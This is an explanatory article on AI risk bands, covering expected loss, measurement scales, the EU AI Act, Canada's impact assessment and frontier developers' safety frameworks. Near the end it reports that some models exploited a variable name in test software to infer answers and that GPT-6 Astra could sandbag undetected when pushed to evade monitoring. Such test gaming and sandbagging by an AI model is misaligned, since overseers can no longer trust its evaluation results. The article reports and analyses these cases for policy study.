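# Risk bands for AI systems: whether ratings such as critical, high, medium and low support sound decisions

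## What is a risk band, and what decisions is it meant to support?

A risk band is one of a few ordered categories, such as low, medium, high and critical, into which an assessor sorts a risk or a whole system. Some frameworks use the terms "tier" or "level" instead. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* lists four categories in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence: unacceptable uses, which the Act prohibits; high-risk uses, which it regulates tightly; limited-risk uses, which it subjects to transparency duties; and minimal-risk uses, which it leaves largely alone. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, sort their models by capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack, that places a model in a band and triggers safeguards once the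 model reaches it.

A band can therefore keep a product off the market, require its maker to add controls, or exempt the maker from all special duties. Whether a one-word rating can support these decisions depends on what it is based on, and the usual starting point is two quantities.

### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), an information security handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it in nearly the same way, using the likelihood of an event and its adverse impact. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns harm to people, with the general standard ISO 31000, which defines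 risk more widely as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and so includes opportunities. AI risk bands mostly concern harm, so the narrower definition is the relevant one here.

Likelihood needs a time period, because a one-in-a-hundred chance per day is a much greater risk than a one-in-a-hundred chance per year. NIST also divides likelihood into the chance that an event begins, such as an attack on a system, and the chance that the event then does damage. Attackers may probe a system every day and still pose a small risk to it if nearly all their attempts fail.

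The simplest way to join likelihood and severity is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms:

Expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first harm within the period and L₁ is its size. Suppose a system has a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 million loss and a 20% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. Its expected loss is $20,000 plus $10,000, or $30,000 a year.

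Some decisions require more information than the expected loss. A 50% chance of losing $40,000 and a one-in-5,000 chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $20,000, but a small company would survive the first loss and might not survive the second. Risk managers use the term "risk bearing capacity" for the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to price, so NIST allows assessors to express a risk as several values, one for each type of impact, as well as a single value.

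Any of these estimates can describe a system before or after its safeguards are counted. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after the assessor accounts for them. Unless the assessor specifies which one a band refers to, "high" could mean a system that is dangerous even with its safeguards or a well-protected one that would be dangerous without them. Frontier developers often use a third measure, marginal risk, which Ziosi and colleagues define as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, such as a competitor's model or the developer's own previous one. If the baseline is already risky, a new model can have low marginal risk and still have high residual risk.

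### Words, scores and numbers

NIST defines three ways to express likelihood and severity. A qualitative assessment uses categories without numbers, such as very low, low, moderate, high and very high. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, so a 2% annual probability is always twice a 1% annual probability. A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins, scales or representative numbers, such as scores from 0 to 100, whose values have no fixed meaning outside the assessment.

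Quantitative assessment best supports a comparison of costs and benefits, but it takes expert time and is less rigorous when its figures contain unstated subjective judgements. Qualitative assessment is easier to convey to decision makers, but its few categories make it hard to prioritise the risks in a list, and experts' ratings may differ widely unless each category has a clear definition or examples. According to NIST's guide, qualitative assessment can be suitable early in a system's life, when there is too little information to support a more detailed method.

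In NIST's example of semi-quantitative bins, one bin runs from 36 to 70 and the next from 71 to 85. NIST notes that the difference between scores of 70 and 71 is relatively insignificant, while the difference between 36 and 70 is relatively significant. If the assessor reports only the bin, readers see a difference between 70 and 71 but none between 36 and 70, because of where the limits fall.

A theory of measurement from psychology helps clarify what such numbers mean. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and distinguishes four types of scale by those rules. To tell them apart, Stevens asked how far one can change the numbers without losing the information they carry.

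| Scale | What the numbers tell | Example from Stevens | Changes that leave the scale intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football players | Swapping any two numbers |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Hardness of minerals | Any relabelling that keeps the order |
| Interval | Equal differences | Temperature in Centigrade | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another |
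| Ratio | Equal ratios, with a true zero | Weight | Multiplying by a positive constant |

Probabilities and dollar losses are measured on ratio scales, so they can be multiplied to give an expected loss. Low, medium, high and critical form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. An assessor could number them 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 5, 20, 1,000, and either set would preserve that order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, illustrates the problem by asking readers to imagine multiplying the words "high risk" and "moderate impact". That calculation has no meaning, but if an analyst replaces the words with 3 and 2, the product of 6 looks like a valid result.

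Stevens was more tolerant of averaging ordinal data than his table suggests. Psychologists did it routinely, and he conceded that it often led to fruitful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps are. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his scheme as a guide to analysis. Whether or not they are right, a list of ordered words doesn't show how far apart the levels are unless someone specifies the distances.

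Designers can tie the words in a rating scale to quantities. A band with measurable limits, such as a probability per year or a number of deaths, is called an anchored band. The UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats and hazards facing the country, anchors its likelihood scale. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the scale's five categories as below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. The limits rise fivefold at each step. The register's impact scale is ordinal, meaning it only ranks hazards by severity, so a reader can tell roughly how much likelier one hazard is than another, but not how much worse.

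### Four uses of a band

Organisations attach bands to quite different decisions, and a band that serves one of them may be useless for another.

The simplest use of a risk band is to decide whether to permit or stop an activity. The AI Act's prohibited tier does this by law, and some developers' frameworks do it by policy. Ziosi and colleagues cite Meta's 2025 framework as one in which crossing a threshold leads to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development". A decision with two outcomes needs only one boundary, so coarse categories can be adequate if the boundary sits where the risk stops being acceptable and the case is not too close to it to call. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses close cases by asking model developers for a safety margin to cover errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

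A band has to be more informative when it is used to choose safeguards. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains on its *Risk levels* page that the AI Act bases the requirements for an application on its level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks use a series of capability thresholds, each with specific safety and security standards. Inherent risk is the natural basis for selecting safeguards, and residual risk for checking whether they are sufficient. Even a correct band doesn't fully determine which safeguards a system needs. A system rated "high" for frequent small failures needs fewer errors, while one rated "high" because it could cause a rare disaster may need a way to be shut down quickly.

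Risk managers usually use bands to decide which risks to address first. An organisation may have forty known hazards and only enough money to deal with five. If it sorts them into four bands, at least one band will contain ten or more hazards, with no ranking among them. Even a sound ranking of all forty would not be enough to decide how to spend the money, because the largest risk may be expensive to reduce and a smaller one cheap. The organisation also needs to know how much risk each available measure would remove.

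Bands also inform outsiders such as ministers, customers, insurers and the public. The British government publishes a version of its risk register that includes a risk matrix, and Sutherland and colleagues point out that many people who encounter such matrices rarely use them. Outsiders usually receive the label without the discussion that produced it. If two developers mean different things by "high", the shared word makes their models look comparable when they are not. As a modest remedy, NIST recommends recording the reasons beside each value, so that readers know why an assessor called something high.

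### An example matrix

The most common tool for producing a risk band is the risk matrix, a table that assigns a band to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. The hypothetical matrix below has four classes on each axis, numbered 1 to 4. Each class covers a tenfold range, and a value on an internal boundary belongs to the higher class. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs at least once in a year, and severity is measured by loss, the total damage in that year. The assessor adds the two class numbers. A sum of 2 or 3 is low, 4 or 5 is medium, 6 is high, and 7 or 8 is critical.

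| Likelihood per year | Loss class 1: $10,000 to $100,000 | Loss class 2: $100,000 to $1 million | Loss class 3: $1 million to $10 million | Loss class 4: $10 million to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 4: 0.1 to 1 | 5, medium | 6, high | 7, critical | 8, critical |
| Class 3: 0.01 to 0.1 | 4, medium | 5, medium | 6, high | 7, critical |
| Class 2: 0.001 to 0.01 | 3, low | 4, medium | 5, medium | 6, high |
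| Class 1: 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2, low | 3, low | 4, medium | 5, medium |

Adding the scores is less arbitrary here than it would be if the levels were words with no numbers attached, because one step up on either axis multiplies the limits by ten. The sum therefore counts factors of ten in the product of likelihood and loss. Industry uses similar schemes. Krisper describes the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 as adding class numbers from three logarithmic scales.

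Now take an online retailer whose AI agent answers customers and can approve refunds. The hazard is that fraudsters find wording that gets false claims approved, and exploit it before staff notice. The retailer has no record of such an attack. Its security team judges the chance of a successful one to be 0.03 a year, which falls in likelihood class 3. The team uses the size of typical refunds and the time staff would need to react to estimate a loss of $400,000, which falls in loss class 2. The two classes add up to five, so the hazard is rated medium.

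The team's two estimates also give an expected loss of $12,000 a year (0.03 times $400,000), which the matrix discards. The same cell covers every hazard from a 0.01 chance of losing $100,000 to just under a 0.1 chance of losing $1 million, so expected losses within it range from $1,000 to nearly $100,000 a year. Such coarse cells can also cause hazards to be ranked in the wrong order.

Suppose the retailer considers a daily limit on refunds that would cut the loss from an attack to $60,000 and leave the likelihood unchanged. The loss drops to class 1, the sum drops to 4, and the residual risk is still medium. Expected loss falls from $12,000 to $1,800 a year. If company policy lets any medium-risk agent run with a monthly review, the band is enough to decide whether the agent can run. To decide whether the limit is worth $5,000 a year, the retailer needs the underlying estimates, which give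 an expected saving of $10,200 a year.

That saving depends on the likelihood estimate of 0.03. If the security team would accept anything from 0.005 to 0.2, the saving could be as little as $1,700 or as much as $68,000, and the case for the limit is no longer certain. The band before the limit is applied also changes within that range, from medium below 0.1 to high at 0.1 and above. An assessor can overstate their knowledge by giving a number, or leave some of it out by giving only a word. For AI systems, where many estimates are weaker than the retailer's, the question is what an assessor loses by replacing an estimate with a word, and when that loss changes the decision.

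## How do AI laws and safety frameworks define their bands?

The retailer's medium rating came from an estimated likelihood and an estimated loss. Most AI schemes instead base their ratings on factors such as a system's purpose, a department's answers to a questionnaire, or the tasks a model can perform. A "high" rating can therefore refer to different properties in different schemes.

### Bands by use: the EU AI Act

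The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, but its classification rules don't require anyone to estimate either for a particular system. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party assessment under that law. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

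Annex III of the EU AI Act lists software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. This classification applies whether an employer uses the software on twenty applicants a year or two million, and regardless of its error rate.

Article 6(3) allows some exceptions. A system with a listed use stays out of the high-risk band if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act gives four conditions, any one of which can qualify a system:

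- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that converts CVs into a common format would probably meet the first condition. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes their personal data to evaluate them, so a tool that scores the same CVs remains high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides for itself whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment before putting the system on the market.

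The EU does consider severity when it revises the list. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already there, and the criteria include how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether it can be reversed. Officials weigh the risk once for a whole class of uses, and every system in the class gets the same label. Companies can learn their legal duties from that label, but it doesn't help a customer work out which of two CV-ranking tools is more likely to treat applicants unfairly.

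According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Bands by score: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government assigns bands with a questionnaire. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete this questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. Points for answers about the project, the algorithm, the decision, its effects and the data add up to a raw impact score. Points for answers about safeguards, such as consultation, data quality checks and privacy protection, add up to a separate mitigation score.

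The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

| Level | Score | Effects that the directive associates with the level |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | Little or no impact, usually reversible and brief |
| II | 26 to 50% | Moderate impact, usually reversible and short-term |
| III | 51 to 75% | High impact, often difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76 to 100% | Very high impact, often irreversible and perpetual |

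To get the final score, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points for its safeguards, and nothing otherwise.

A hypothetical system that recommends which disability claims to refuse has a raw impact score of 56%. The department has earned 79% of the mitigation points, which is too low for a deduction, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision on each claim. If the department adds one small safeguard that raises its mitigation score to 80%, the final score falls to 47.6% (0.56 times 0.85) and the system drops to Level II. The department then no longer needs the much larger safeguard of a human decision, because a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement.

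The cut-off can also put two systems in the wrong order. A second system with a raw impact score of 52% and a mitigation score of 79% stays at Level III, a higher band than the first system's, even though its raw impact is lower and its safeguards are almost the same.

The percentages are shares of the available points, so a score of 50% doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 25%. The questionnaire awards points for intense public scrutiny of a project as well as for effects that are hard to reverse, and the total depends on how many points its designers gave each answer. An advantage of the method is that a department must answer the same questions for every system, so a reader can trace a level back to the answers behind it.

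### Bands by capability: OpenAI

Developers of frontier models mostly define their bands by what a model can do. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta (OpenAI, 2023), had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. It applied them separately to cybersecurity, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, to persuasion, and to model autonomy. "Low" meant that the category was not yet a significant problem, and "critical" was the maximum level of concern. OpenAI called its thresholds for the upper three levels speculative and expected to refine them.

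The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table below paraphrases both versions for the areas they share. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. A hardened target is one with strong defences.

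| Level | Cybersecurity, 2023 | Cybersecurity, 2025 | CBRN, 2023 | Biological and chemical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with non-programming work, such as translation | No such level | Is about as useful as textbooks or search engines | No such level |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time for key tasks | No such level | Helps existing experts create a known threat | No such level |
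| High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or executes an attack from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or a person with basic training create a threat | Helps a novice with a basic technical background create a known threat |
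| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits across all software projects, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Develops zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the production cycle unaided | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle unaided |

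OpenAI's 2025 revision kept the names High and Critical but changed their meanings. In 2023, a model that could help anyone create a known biological weapon was Critical. Under the 2025 wording, that ability alone makes it High. In cybersecurity, Critical became easier to reach, because it now requires zero-day exploits in "many" critical systems rather than exploits in all software. A chart of OpenAI's ratings from 2023 to 2026 would therefore combine two scales.

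OpenAI also defines the two levels in general terms. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical capabilities present a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". Under OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

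That definition gives a rough number for the size of the harm, but OpenAI gives none for its probability. The framework doesn't specify how large an increase is "significant" or how large a risk is "meaningful". Both levels also refer to the same minimum harm, and they differ in whether the route to that harm already exists. A High model that thousands of criminals could use without safeguards might therefore have a larger expected loss than a Critical model that only a few vetted researchers can use.

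Some of the thresholds contain numbers of another kind. In the self-improvement category, a model is Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The number makes it easier to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. But it measures the speed of research, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much harm the acceleration would cause.

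A model can also be dangerous in an area for which OpenAI has no band, so the lack of a rating is not evidence of low risk. The company tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It has put some other capabilities, including autonomous replication and the ability to undermine safeguards, into a research category without High or Critical thresholds. That category also includes nuclear and radiological risks, partly because OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse.

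### Why OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium"

OpenAI says it removed the low and medium levels because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is only partly convincing. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, so the boundary between medium and high determined whether a model could be deployed, while the one between low and medium had no such role. OpenAI kept the boundary between medium and high as the High threshold and removed the names of the levels beneath it.

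The case for keeping those names is that they distinguished between models that now have no level. In 2023, a model no more useful to a weapons expert than a search engine would have been rated low, and one that gave the expert substantial help would have been rated medium. Without those levels, outsiders can no longer easily see when a model is approaching the High threshold. This matters more for planning and public oversight than for the release decision. OpenAI does commit to publishing capability evaluations with its major releases, and these can be more informative than a level, though they are harder to compare over the years.

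OpenAI's levels also changed from rating risk in 2023 to rating capability in 2025. In 2023, OpenAI rated risk before and after safeguards, so a high-risk model could become medium when its safeguards worked. Under the 2025 levels, a High model stays High even with safeguards, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, separately considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

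OpenAI's old release limit of medium applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the company could already have released a model with high inherent risk if its safeguards had brought the rating down to medium. This qualifies Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, after previously refusing to release anything above medium. The revision removed the requirement that residual risk fall to a named level. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the new version with clearer thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. It concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

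OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. The framework itself also calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. If it does, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

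OpenAI kept the wording of its Critical cyber threshold when it restated the threshold in 2026 for its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra became the first model at that level in September. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that extends beyond the current version of the framework containing the threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting that framework.

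### Anthropic's move from levels to thresholds

Anthropic has gradually stopped using numbered levels to describe models. In the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could refer to a model or to a set of safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds that trigger those safeguards. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under the ASL-2 standard if the model's capabilities were far enough from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment.

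Under that system, "ASL-3" described how strongly Anthropic protected a model. A reader who took it for a risk rating could easily rank models in the wrong order, since a capable model with ASL-3 safeguards might pose less residual risk than a weaker model without them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of 8 July, sets four thresholds and doesn't combine them into an overall level:

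- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
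- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research and development.** AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

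The third threshold depends on use as well as capability. The same model could reach it inside an AI company, where the model might influence the training of its successors, but fall short of it in a shop that uses the model to answer customers' questions.

Anthropic tried to make the fourth threshold measurable. One way to cross it is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for two years' worth of AI progress to happen in one, plausibly in large part because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

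Even with those numbers, the company has had to revise the definition twice in 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains in its list of updates that the February wording could mean a doubling of either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified overall progress. In July it decided that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the total pace unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Applying it requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI, which no one can observe directly.

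In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which was one reason it gave for moving away from levels. A model may be well ahead in cybersecurity and unremarkable in biology, and a single level can hide the difference. The company also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It now recommends that developers whose models reach a threshold make a strong argument that they have contained the specific risk. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility may lead developers to disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

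The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less automatic than before. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to unilaterally. Anthropic does commit to delaying development and deployment in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and no strong argument yet that it has contained catastrophic risk. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore have different obligations under the same policy, depending on who is ahead.

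Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still uses the word "low", but to describe the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) rather than a capability. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a "low" rating in cybersecurity meant that the model could give an attacker little help. A very capable model could therefore be low in Anthropic's sense and critical in OpenAI's.

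### Other developers' levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if its developer takes no measures to reduce it. Several levels refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is closer to expected loss than OpenAI's definitions are. But the framework doesn't give the probability of harm that would count as reaching a level.

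Meta's 2025 framework has moderate, high and critical levels, defined by how far a model contributes to a catastrophic scenario. A high model would help significantly but not enough for someone to carry out the scenario. A critical model would uniquely enable someone to carry it out, and the developer can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta's policy is to withhold a high model until mitigations bring it down to moderate, and to stop developing a critical one. OpenAI can release a model that it still rates High if safeguards are in place, so a high rating rules out release at Meta but not at OpenAI.

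In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework whose bands describe what a developer should do next. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits of tolerable risk. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. The yellow zone calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and the red zone calls for a suspension of development, deployment or both. Assessors consider the deployment environment and the source of the threat along with the model's capabilities, so a model's zone can change without any change to the model.

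### Tiers under the EU Code of Practice

EU law also lets developers define their own levels, within limits. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, they define "systemic risk tiers" for four specified risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

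The tiers must be measurable. Developers must define them by model capabilities, and may add a model's behavioural tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. Developers must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The Code doesn't fix the number of tiers or the boundaries between them, so Tier 2 can mean different things at two companies that both comply.

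OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of the Code and of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It exists alongside the company's Preparedness Framework and has three tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control. Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are also very close. Tier 1 covers models below those thresholds, which in effect restores a lower band that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. It merges much of the old low and medium bands, since Tier 1 for CBRN includes both minimal advantage over a search engine and minor help to experts.

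This second framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI therefore uses nearly identical capability descriptions for minimum harms that differ more than a hundredfold in dollars. Someone who knows only that a model is in Tier 2, or that it is High, can't infer the size of the expected harm from the label.

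OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but its tier descriptions contain no probabilities. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It gives no tier descriptions for harmful manipulation, which it says monitoring after release may address better than tests beforehand. That may be right, but one of the Code's four specified risks still has no published scale.

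The table compares the schemes by what they put into bands and what happens as a result.

| Scheme | What it bands | What anchors the bands | Who assigns the band | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems, by intended use | Lists of uses and regulated products | The provider, under the Act's rules | Prohibition, high-risk duties, transparency duties or no special duties |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Automated decision systems in federal government | Shares of questionnaire points | The department that plans to use the system | Requirements that rise by level, including human final decisions from Level III |
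| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Model capabilities | Described tasks, with a minimum size of harm | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risks, mainly by capability | Described tasks, with a lower minimum size of harm | OpenAI | Mitigations until the company judges residual risk acceptable |
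| Anthropic | Capabilities and some settings of use | Four described thresholds, some with numbers | Anthropic | Company safeguards and a recommended safety argument |
| Google DeepMind | Model capabilities | Described help towards severe harm | Google DeepMind | Security and deployment mitigations |
| Meta | Contribution to catastrophic scenarios | Described scenarios and degree of help | Meta | Release, no release or a stop to development |
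| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Risk in a deployment setting | Yellow and red lines | The developer that adopts the framework | Routine deployment, controlled deployment or suspension |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks of general-purpose models | Measurable tiers that each developer defines | The developer | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |

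## How is a model placed in a band in practice?

No test directly measures whether a model could help a novice create a biological weapon, so developers test the model on related tasks and judge from the results whether it reaches the band's threshold. They then decide which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company published its conclusions at several stages.

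### OpenAI's procedure

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assigns a level and decides what to do about it in five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on tasks related to a capability threshold. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.
2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.
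3. The group decides that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive". A deep dive can involve laboratory studies, expert consultations or tests by outside organisations.
4. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards.
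5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The group bases a model's level on its test scores and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how reliable the tests are. This lets the group discount a faulty test, but two panels could assign different levels based on the same scores. The framework doesn't specify how many indicative thresholds a model must pass for the group to rate it High.

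The group's power is limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair, can reject its recommendations, and can make decisions without it.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

OpenAI treats the result of any round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers have limited time and users may later find better prompts, train the model further or connect it to better tools. To get closer to the model's full ability, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, at its highest settings and with the best tools available.

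If the testers' score is a lower bound on the highest score anyone could obtain from the model, a score at or above the indicative threshold shows that the model can reach the threshold, but a score below it doesn't show that the model can't. Suppose the threshold is 60, the model scores 52, and earlier models gained up to 10 points when people found better ways to use them. The new model might then reach 62, so the testers can't rule out that it is over the threshold.

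A developer can put a model in the higher band because the evidence doesn't rule that band out, which is called precautionary placement. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of adding safeguards the model doesn't need and the cost of omitting safeguards it does need. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of that is above 1% ($50 million divided by $5 billion). A developer could therefore sensibly treat a model as Critical while believing that it probably isn't.

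OpenAI's framework sets no such probability, and no fixed margin below an indicative threshold within which the company should err on the side of caution. OpenAI commits only to taking the uncertainty into account.

A model may score too high because it saw the test questions during training or found a shortcut. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company retired a biology test partly because some interim versions of its models had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection in experiments that pushed it to evade monitoring. The lower-bound rule helps with sandbagging but not with inflated scores.

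Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to whether a model meets the threshold. A model that answers written questions about laboratory work might be much less helpful to a beginner who has to do that work.

### Biology: High as a precaution

OpenAI's rating of Astra in biology shows how these uncertainties affect a placement. The High threshold concerns help for novices who want to create known threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for these novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge, which people usually gain from experience. It therefore used four tests of laboratory problem-solving, along with outside testing, earlier laboratory studies, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

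| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Troubleshooting of published protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80%, the experts' consensus score | 63.33% | 90.00% |
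| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of experts | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its original scores and three after OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. OpenAI makes this adjustment because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. The adjustment gives a cautious upper estimate of how the model would have done on the questions it refused.

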